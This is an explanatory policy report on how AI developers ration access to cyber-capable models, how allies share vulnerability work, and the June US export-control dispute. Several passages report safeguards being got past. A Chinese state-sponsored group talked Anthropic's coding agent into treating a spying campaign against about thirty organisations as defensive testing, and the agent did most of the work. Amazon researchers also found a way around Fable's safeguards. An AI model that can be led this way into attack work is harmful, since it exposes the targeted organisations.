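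Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing a scarce tool on this basis is sensible, but it favours companies that sell widely over those that serve one region. A utility with two million customers has little chance of being included. It has to hope that its suppliers are, and that they check the products it uses.

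Anthropic said there were more than 15 countries but did not publish a list. The Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, named 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives the same list, by way of TechCrunch. The list must be incomplete, so Britain's absence from it is only weak evidence that Britain was left out.

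Access can be uneven even within one country, as it was in Britain. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview gave British banks a rough idea of the threat, but unlike JPMorganChase, those banks could not run the model on their own payment software. The Financial Stability Board was in a similar position, since Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief it, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026). Banks still need the model itself, even if regulators pass on what they learn in briefings.

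### How the European Union got access

In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its cybersecurity model, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier praised the company's "transparency". He said that officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to its models, Cyber Daily reported.

That changed within weeks, when Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos. Chatham House noted that the EU then confirmed Anthropic had made an offer. OpenAI's move may have led Anthropic to make the offer sooner, but Anthropic may equally have planned it as part of the June expansion.

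The American export controls of June soon gave Europeans reason to wonder whether they could rely on such access. ENISA also runs no banks or power stations, so its access protects them only if its staff find flaws in products that European operators use and tell the right supplier.

European companies had a second option in the meantime. OpenAI announced cybersecurity partnerships with European telecom and financial firms in May, according to *OpenAI expands cyber push with enterprise security partnerships in Europe* (Miller, 2026). With two developers competing, a refusal from one is less serious.

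Most countries have had no such choice. Chatham House, a London think tank, warned in June that the rest of the world was excluded from these capabilities. India is an intermediate case, since it belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes but appears on the Financial Times's list. On 3 December its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, met Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, in New Delhi. Jaishankar wrote afterwards that they had discussed technology collaborations and "the importance of trusted partnerships", Hindustan Times reported. His account did not mention Mythos, power grids or banks, so it does not establish whether India was asking for more access.

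### Three levels of access since October

The programme that absorbed Project Glasswing in October is called the Cyber Verification Program. It has three levels, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) set out in detail:

| Level | Who may apply | What the model will help with | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Teams protecting systems they own or maintain, including infrastructure operators; smaller security firms; open-source maintainers; researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | A few days |
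| Red Team Access | Internal and government test teams and security testing firms, but no individuals | The same, plus simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | Possibly a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | A limited group with authority to test systems such as power grids, telecom networks and interbank transfers | Work on those systems, with the fewest blocks | Together with the US government |

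The access level makes a large difference to what the same model will do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack, with five attempts at each challenge per access level. For an ordinary user, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. These are Anthropic's own results on a small test. They suggest that the safeguards work as intended on straightforward requests, but don't show whether they would stop someone who disguises an attack as routine maintenance.

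For the power company in the example, the new scheme is better than what was available in the spring. The company can apply on its own and expect an answer within days. Its engineers can then have the model check whether a suspected flaw in a substation router is real. But a team that wants the fewest restrictions for a test of the grid itself needs the top level of access. A German or Japanese grid operator would therefore need approval from Anthropic, an American company, which reviews top-level applicants with the US government.

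### Daybreak and OpenAI's work with NATO

OpenAI has argued for giving a wider group of users access from the start. It thinks restricting the strongest models to a limited group of approved partners is the wrong approach because attackers can already do real harm with weaker ones, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. The first of five aims in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* is "democratizing cyber defense".

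Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May, puts this into practice. It originally had three tiers: the general model GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for authorised attack tests. CyberScoop reported that users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had to pass stricter identity checks. OpenAI later described two levels. Daybreak Blue uses its mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. That is about ten times the membership of Project Glasswing after the June expansion, but the comparison overstates OpenAI's lead because its total includes users who have only the mainline models.

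Its most prominent foreign user is NATO. On 17 November OpenAI said that it was giving the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs and protects NATO's networks. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reported that the alliance had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the figure as raw input and output, and a model that reads the same program many times can run up a large total quickly. The figure measures how much NATO used the tools, not how many flaws anyone repaired.

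OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise organised by NATO's cyber defence centre. Participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. OpenAI also has partnerships with ENISA and with the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine uses OpenAI's tools against threats to civilian infrastructure, Yeni Şafak reported.

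Of these, the work in Ukraine comes closest to what operators need. NATO's agency defends NATO's networks, and a Polish power company gains from that only if the agency shares what it learns. The national agencies are better placed to help because they already advise operators in their own countries and know some of the engineers.

### Reaching power and water companies through their contractors

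Makers of operational technology (OT) and the firms that protect it had complained in the spring about being left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout. "There's definitely an annoyance in the OT world," one unnamed person said in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), adding that the people who decided on the first Glasswing members "weren't thinking in those terms". The omission was hard to defend, because hackers backed by Tehran had disrupted Rockwell Automation control systems in several infrastructure sectors during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

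On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program with Rockwell as a founding partner. Discussing Project Glasswing at the launch, the company acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Through the new program, it offers frontier models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to firms that already protect infrastructure. These firms look for flaws in their customers' systems and fix them.

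*Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners. Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber specialise in industrial security, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell more general security products. Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC are consultancies, and Rockwell and Hitachi make industrial equipment. Under this arrangement, a power company does not have to apply for access, because its contractor brings the model and, ideally, an engineer who knows, for example, that a certain breaker cannot be switched off in August.

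That knowledge matters more in a substation than in an office. Dragos points out that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding tools on ordinary IT, while industrial software stays in service much longer and its flaws carry different risks. Hitachi (2026) calls for engineers to redesign industrial systems on the assumption that attacks will happen.

Sabin found it unclear how the programme's partners would handle the hardest part, which is testing and installing fixes without disrupting a utility's service. Some of these systems are also "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026).

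### Should a company decide who gets help first?

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members, and for two months a water utility that was left out had no obvious way to appeal. Voters cannot remove the people who made that choice. The whole justification for restricting access is the developer's claim about how dangerous the model is, but the restriction also makes that claim hard for outsiders to check, as Ee and Kraprayoon concede.

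Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting with services whose loss would do immediate and widespread harm, such as electricity and water, and with software that many sectors depend on. A government can list these services and software using information that no developer has.

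In Anthropic's defence, somebody had to choose quickly, and the company corrected its worst omission within two months by adding power, water and communications. A government committee might still have been deciding on its criteria in June. But American government leadership would solve only part of the problem for allies, because a French utility would have no more say over the US government's list than over Anthropic's.

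### Free access as a way to win customers

Developers also have a commercial interest in giving defenders access. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, a trade analysis, calls Project Glasswing Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning an advantage that makes it hard for competitors to take its customers. It notes that the June expansion coincided with news that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing and had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. A list of 200 important institutions that rely on Anthropic's model would interest investors.

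The partners have their own products to sell. Hitachi joined Project Glasswing in June and launched a security service called HMAX Cyber in September. It says it will use what it learns in the October programme to improve that service. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that approved firms can build OpenAI's models into their security products.

Help from a developer that hopes to make a sale is still useful, because the flaws it finds are just as dangerous to a utility, and a free programme with no business behind it might not last. The main risk is that a defender builds its daily work around one developer's tools while using free credits, then finds that it can afford neither to stay nor to leave. So far there are signs that customers are avoiding this. Accenture works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dylan Browne, who heads NATO's communications agency,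 said that studying its use of the models would help it "optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". A town's water department probably cannot bargain as these large institutions can, and it is the kind of customer most likely to take whatever is offered free.

### Operators without money or staff

Both companies have responded to the complaint about cost with subsidies. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships, with priority for defenders short of resources, according to Mboizi's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (2026). Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million in credits for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches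 $15M cyber defense program for state, local, tribal and territorial*. The full $15 million would cover 150 awards of that size, and the United States has tens of thousands of local governments. Anthropic did not say whether partners in its October infrastructure programme would get the model free or who would pay for the computing.

A shortage of skilled staff is the bigger problem. A utility that gets $100,000 in credits still needs someone who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and knows how installing the fix will affect the pumps. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that markets will be slow to supply such people because small operators are scattered, have little money and cannot match bank salaries. They want governments to pay for engineers who work inside these organisations, and for replicas of control systems on which operators can test tools safely. A US federal health research agency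 already offers a model for part of this. It is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building a digital copy of a hospital for testing.

OpenAI's experience with water systems suggests that direct help can work. According to the company, which had good reason to publicise a success, teams there reviewed code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting the water supply. But this help combined a model with engineers, which is much more expensive than providing access to the model alone. The objection therefore holds against the idea that access alone protects small operators, but not against providing access along with engineers. Allied countries need those engineers as well, as Ee and Kraprayoon say explicitly.

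### What a foreign developer learns

An operator that uses another country's model may reveal its own weaknesses to the developer. Under its verification programme, Anthropic must keep users' data so that it can watch for misuse. Dragos contributes its Glasswing findings to Anthropic's combined reporting. Over time, a developer could build up a record of flaws in the software that runs several countries' power and payment systems. Foreign spies would want to steal that record, and American authorities might have the legal power to demand some of it.

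How much the developer learns depends on what the operator asks the model to examine. If the router manufacturer submits its source code, Anthropic may learn that the router has a flaw, but not that the power company has 40 of them or which substations they serve. If a contractor points the model at the power company's live network, the records may contain both the flaw and those details. Examining live networks is more valuable to defenders, and the October programme encourages it.

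Anthropic has promised a partial remedy that would let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, with its safeguards against misuse still in place. It said in October that this would be ready later in the autumn. Until then, only organisations that Anthropic had already approved for use without data retention could use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1 that way, according to Help Net Security. An allied government worried about data retention can start with suppliers' code, where the exposure is smaller, and hold back network plans and live systems until the operator controls the records.

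## The case for joint defence between allied states

Allied governments have mostly dealt with AI developers separately. The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic over access for ENISA, Canadian officials met Canadian banks, and Australia's Home Affairs department planned briefings for Australian operators. Supporters of joint defence think this duplicates work and leaves gaps. They want allied states to test models together, divide up the search for flaws in software they all use, and share warnings and fixes quickly.

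### Why one country's repairs protect another

The manufacturer of the faulty router probably sells it in Canada, Germany and Japan as well as the United States. The code contains the same mistake everywhere, and the same patch fixes it. If four national agencies search that code separately, they all spend time finding one mistake while other products go unchecked. They could instead each check a different product and share what they find.

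Banks in different countries also share suppliers. Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board wrote to the G20 in August that frontier AI could undermine confidence across the financial system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He told banks and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", Martin reported. The Bank of England can ask British banks how they would cope if a cloud company failed, but that company's engineers and most of its other customers may be abroad.

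Payments, electricity and telecom traffic cross borders too, so a failure in one country can do damage in another:

- In August 2003 a fault in an Ohio utility's alarm software kept its control room from noticing that power lines were failing. The blackout that followed hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.
- In 2016 thieves broke into the network of Bangladesh's central bank and sent false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. About $81 million ended up in the Philippines.
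- In February 2022 Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. A German company lost remote contact with some 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept running.

None of these cases involved frontier AI, and the blackout was an accident.

Which countries should cooperate depends partly on the sector, because different sectors connect different countries. Australia and New Zealand have no power lines to any other country. Britain's undersea power cables run to Ireland and continental Europe, which are outside the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes partnership is therefore poorly suited to protecting electricity, except between the United States and Canada. It is better suited to protecting software, which all five countries buy from many of the same companies.

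Allies also have few people who can test these models well. Experts have to build simulated networks for the tests. One that the British and American institutes use has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, according to CAISI (2026). Britain's institute has three years of experience in this work. Australia was still setting up its own institute in May 2026, when it signed a memorandum with Britain on sharing expertise, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). A small country that wants to understand a model this year will learn more by using another country's tests than by hiring a team to develop its own.

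### An illustration with two allies and one flaw

Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding and fixing a flaw costs 6 and saves each of two allies 5. An ally that does the work alone pays 6 to save 5, so neither starts. If they split the cost, each pays 3 to save 5 and ends up 2 better off.

But each ally would do better still if the other paid for everything. The table gives the result for allies A and B, assuming that an ally left to pay alone does the whole job:

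| | B pays | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 5 |
| **A refuses** | A gains 5, B loses 1 | Nobody gains or loses |

Whatever B does, A does better by refusing to pay. If B pays, A gains 5 by refusing instead of 2 by paying, and if B refuses, A avoids losing 1. B faces the same choice, so both refuse and the flaw stays open. Economists call this free-riding, and it arises here because a published patch protects everyone who installs it, including countries that paid nothing.

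An agreement can solve the problem if each ally promises to contribute only when the other does. An ally that refuses then gains nothing, because the other will not go ahead alone at a loss, while one that contributes gains 2. Real allies also face thousands of flaws, so a state that takes without giving can expect less help next time. But each ally must be able to see what the other contributed, which is easy with money and difficult with secret intelligence work.

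Allies also have unequal stakes. If the flaw would cost the United States 8 and fixing it costs 6, the United States gains 2 even if it pays for the whole fix. Its smaller ally knows this and can wait for it to pay. The flaw gets fixed, but American officials have reason to complain that their country paid for all of it.

One objection to the illustration is that governments rarely write patches. The router manufacturer has customers in both countries and can recover its costs from all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for part of the search themselves, partly to win business. Where a company already pays, governments have little need to agree on sharing the cost. The illustration fits better where nobody can charge for the repair. Examples are open-source software that volunteers maintain and old equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports, and infrastructure operators depend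 on a good deal of both.

### Keeping a flaw secret for espionage

An ally can also break the bargain by finding the flaw and keeping it secret. Suppose the two allies have already spent the 6, and ally A's intelligence service realises it could use the flaw to read a rival's messages. This is worth 7 to A as long as nobody fixes the flaw, while a repair is worth only 5 to A, so A gains 2 by saying nothing. B loses the 5 it was counting on and may never find out why. Together, the allies get 7 instead of 10.

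The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used an exploit for it, called EternalBlue, for spying. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The next month North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so hospitals that installed it promptly were protected. But hospitals would have had years instead of two months to install a patch if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first found it.

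The United States makes these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the White House published rules in November 2017. It works roughly like this:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public and the supplier reports it to the NSA, which runs the process's secretariat.
2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to say whether they agree with the reporting agency's proposal to disclose it or keep it.
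3. If they disagree and cannot settle the matter, a review board decides, by vote if necessary. The board includes the Treasury and the departments of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, as well as the CIA and the Defense Department.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the supplier, normally within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision each year.

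The rules favour disclosing a flaw unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. The board has to weigh how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how useful it is for intelligence and how disclosure would affect relations with other countries. It can also choose a middle course, such as telling allied governments in secret so they can protect their own networks.

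Allies still have no seat on the board and usually cannot learn what it decided. Agreements with foreign partners can also restrict what the board may disclose. If a British agency gives the NSA a flaw on condition of secrecy, the American Treasury may never get to argue for a repair. Close intelligence cooperation can therefore leave more flaws unrepaired. Britain has a similar process, which its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, described publicly in 2018.

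Frontier models weaken the argument for keeping flaws secret. A secret flaw is useful to a spy only until somebody else finds it, and a rival with a good model can now search the same code with little effort. A state that expects its rivals to find the flaw within months gives up less by telling the supplier today. But models may also give agencies far more flaws to consider, and a board that reviews disputed cases one at a time would struggle with thousands. The process binds only government agencies, so developers can avoid the question of whether to disclose by reporting the flaws they find directly to suppliers. However, US intelligence agencies had early access to Mythos 5, and allies cannot tell what those agencies did with any flaws they found.

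### What allied governments have agreed

Britain has been the busiest partner in the agreements made so far. None of the published texts commits a government to share a model or an unpatched flaw. They mostly cover methods and general information, as the table sets out:

| Arrangement | Warnings and information | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI joint assessments | Published results for particular models | Shared tests |
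| Australia–UK memorandum, 25 May | Emerging capabilities and risks | Testing practice |
| Five Country Ministerial, 25–26 August | Discussion of risks, with no duty to warn | Lessons from exercises |
| UK–US AI defence partnership, 22 September | No published terms | Compatible defence systems, as an aim |
| UK–Canada partnership, 13 October | AI risks, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Testing practice and standards |
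| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Coordination after a financial cyber incident | Exercises and non-binding principles |
| Financial Stability Board | Public warnings and briefings for members | Advice to authorities and banks |

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have done the most concrete work. They have tested models together since 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a week after its release and before its developer was due to publish the trained parameters. The assessment gave officials in both countries the same results and a few days to prepare. Cooperation was easy here because neither government had any reason to protect the model from the other.

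American models have been harder to share. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not been able to test it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported from unnamed sources that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. AISI has not lost access altogether, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

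In October Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He also said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, and the American government has apparently been able to delay that access by asking.

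Interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They also discussed which model features might call for extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from their national AI exercises. They set no deadline for access and did not say which organisations should get it. Six days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which nobody in four of the five countries could use. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for this, but the ministers' commitment gave those four countries no way to challenge the decision.

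The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the UK–US partnership at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, saying the two countries were developing it to protect Britain's critical infrastructure (*PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham, 2026). It will bring together a British military AI taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office to speed up "the delivery of trusted, interoperable capabilities", according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The newspaper gave sea lanes and air space as examples of the infrastructure the partnership would protect. The partnership could help the two countries' armed forces work together, but banks and telephone companies cannot yet tell whether they will benefit.

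The UK–Canada agreement is more modest and more useful to civilian agencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments said they would set up regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, pass sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, and work on common security standards. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Neither country hosts the developers of the strongest models, so neither can promise the other access to one. They can share what their testers learn, which would spare Canada from repeating some of Britain's work.

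### Cooperation between finance officials

Finance ministries and central banks have cooperated against cyber attacks for longer than the AI institutes have existed. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, made up of officials from the seven countries' financial authorities, works on issues ranging from ransomware to coordinating the G7's response to an attack on the financial sector, according to the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). In 2026 the group held an exercise in cross-border coordination. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said in the bank's *G7 2026 cross-border coordination exercise* (2026) that the exercise improved the countries' resilience "both individually and collectively".

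A joint exercise can fix problems that a better AI model cannot. If an attack stops a payment system used in London and Toronto, officials have to know whom to call, what to tell the public and when it is safe to reconnect a bank that other banks have cut off. They can work this out in advance without sharing any secret vulnerabilities.

The group has been more cautious about AI. In a September 2025 statement, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to monitor AI developments and work with companies and academics, but it set no guidance or regulatory expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, *Managing AI-related cyber risks*, 2025). The statement also came out months before Mythos Preview. In June 2026, the G7 leaders went a little further. They called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information, and assigned finance ministers and central bank governors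 to examine AI's risks and opportunities (MLex, *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*, 2026).

The Financial Stability Board has a wider membership, so it can do less with sensitive information. According to the Financial Stability Board (2026), Bailey called on authorities to support the safe release of models, and on financial institutions to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. The board cannot enforce these requests. Bailey had also asked for the briefing that Anthropic planned to give members in May on weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Mythos AI raises banking cyber risk concerns, FSB briefing planned* (2026). The members include authorities from across the G20, which includes China and Russia. Anthropic could safely describe the general danger to such an audience,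 but giving details of unpatched flaws would have been reckless.

### Proposals for closer cooperation

*Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a paper from the transatlantic think tank the German Marshall Fund, proposes a working group on frontier AI between the United States and Europe. The US government abruptly cut off access to two Anthropic models in June, and the paper argues that such disputes will recur unless the two sides have somewhere to settle them. The group would build on a planned agreement between the United States and the EU to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules, which they have promised to pursue as part of their trade deal. The paper also calls for a wider coalition of allies to agree on common safety requirements, terms of access and export controls.

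The paper gives two good reasons to think joint defence could work. Trust between European and American cyber specialists survived the June dispute because they had spent years sharing intelligence and responding to attacks together. The allies also have something to offer in return for access. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, so Washington needs their help to make its export controls effective.

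A working group would still have had trouble preventing the June cut-off. The US Commerce Department acted within days, on national security grounds, and the proposal includes no duty to consult allies first. Even a short notice period would help a European bank that uses an American model to monitor its network, because the bank could switch to another tool before losing access. A joint defence agreement would also have to cover how allies share flaws and fixes, and the paper offers little on this.

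At a working lunch with leaders at the G7 summit in France that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went further and called for an American-led coalition with binding rules and safety standards, according to the German Marshall Fund. The coalition would organise access to advanced models, keep adversaries from buying advanced chips, and cooperate on dangers including cyberattack and bioterrorism. The companies would have to follow the rules themselves, which makes their appeal more credible. But they would also benefit from chip controls that hold back Chinese competitors, and American leadership would leave the allies dependent on Washington. The information-sharing in the leaders' closing statement fell far short of binding rules.

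Chatham House considers the problem for middle powers, countries that have some international influence but are not superpowers. It argues that earlier cyber crises taught them that they are stronger together. The argument is convincing for testing, training and bargaining. A developer that can ignore one country's request will find it harder to ignore ten that buy its products together. Canada has tried to organise such a group, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought like-minded ministers together on 18 September. But if no member has a frontier model, the group still has to get one from somebody else.

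### Secrecy, different laws and slow agreement

The most useful warnings are often the hardest to share. If an intelligence agency learns of a planned attack by reading the attackers' messages, a detailed warning could reveal that it can read them. A partner that receives the warning usually needs the agency's permission to pass it on. A report sent through Five Eyes channels therefore reaches cleared Canadian officials, but not the engineer at a Canadian power company until somebody writes a version without the secret parts. Agencies can speed this up by separating the instructions from the evidence, because the engineer needs to know which connection to block but not how the agency found out.

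Legal differences between allies can also discourage developers from sharing test results. The EU has an AI Act, while Britain has no single AI law, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes. A developer may willingly show the British government a worrying test result under a voluntary agreement, but hesitate if the government will pass it to the European Commission, which can fine the company. Governments could promise not to use shared test results for enforcement, but regulators would then be giving up evidence they might need.

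Testing methods have also differed. OpenAI and Anthropic both complained that the British and American institutes lacked a common standard, Raconteur reported. The joint assessment in July partly answers this complaint, since both institutes endorsed the same tests. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to develop shared practices with developers and other governments. These could later become formal standards, but the institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

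Larger groups take longer to agree. The German Marshall Fund argues that existing export-control groups cannot keep up with AI because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. The G20 could be slower still. Burnham wants it to adopt a single set of global AI principles during Britain's presidency in 2027, but Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that President Trump rejects global rules. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way. This flexibility makes agreement easier but also lets a government sign the principles and change little at home.

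Britain and Canada could agree faster because there were only two of them and they already exchanged intelligence. But small groups leave out countries that the members need. Japan and Germany make much of the industrial equipment used in Five Eyes power stations, and neither belongs to the partnership. If an American agency finds a flaw in a Japanese control unit and shares it only with the other four members, all five can isolate their own units, but only the Japanese manufacturer can write the patch.

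## The case for government control over who may use the models

A Japanese manufacturer can use an American model to search its control units for flaws only while the United States allows it. Supporters of government control think this is right because they see a model that can find and exploit flaws at scale as a strategic capability, closer to a missile part than to office software. They want the government of the country that hosts the developer to decide who may use such a model, in allied countries as well as rival ones.

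Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued in October that export controls can keep AI developers in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The US government had already tried this on Anthropic in June.

### Why a government might want the final decision

A developer can check a customer's documents and monitor its accounts, but it has no intelligence service to find out whether the customer works for a foreign army. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had convinced the company's coding agent it was doing defensive testing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Few of the break-ins succeeded, but the group had used the model while Anthropic was supervising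 its use.

Supporters also want governments to be able to act quickly. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model and weakest once the capability has spread. If officials wait for proof of harm, a foreign laboratory may copy what it needs before they act. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a sweeping suspension the conservative choice because officials can stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

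The licensing rule has to cover users in allied countries because their logins can be stolen. An intruder who steals a Canadian utility's login can use the model too. American officials cannot inspect the utility's security or discipline its staff, but they can require precautions before granting it a licence.

Anthropic accepts part of this case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When the government used its power days later, the company objected mainly to the evidence and the procedure.

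### The June directive and its reversal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking tasks, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The host of ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* said Jassy's call took place on Thursday 11 June.

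The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

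On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", in any country. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

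According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence services but did not explain which of their activities the models would help. Early accounts differ on whether he gave a reason, but both are compatible with this. The Straits Times reported that he gave none, while Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relayed a Reuters report that he had pointed to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

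Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Lutnick relented in two stages:

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person | Licence required for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence required for listed partners, their foreign staff or Anthropic's own foreign staff | Licence still required |
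| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown says the second letter came one week after the first, but the gap was two weeks. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July, the day after they ended.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company also trained a new filter. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

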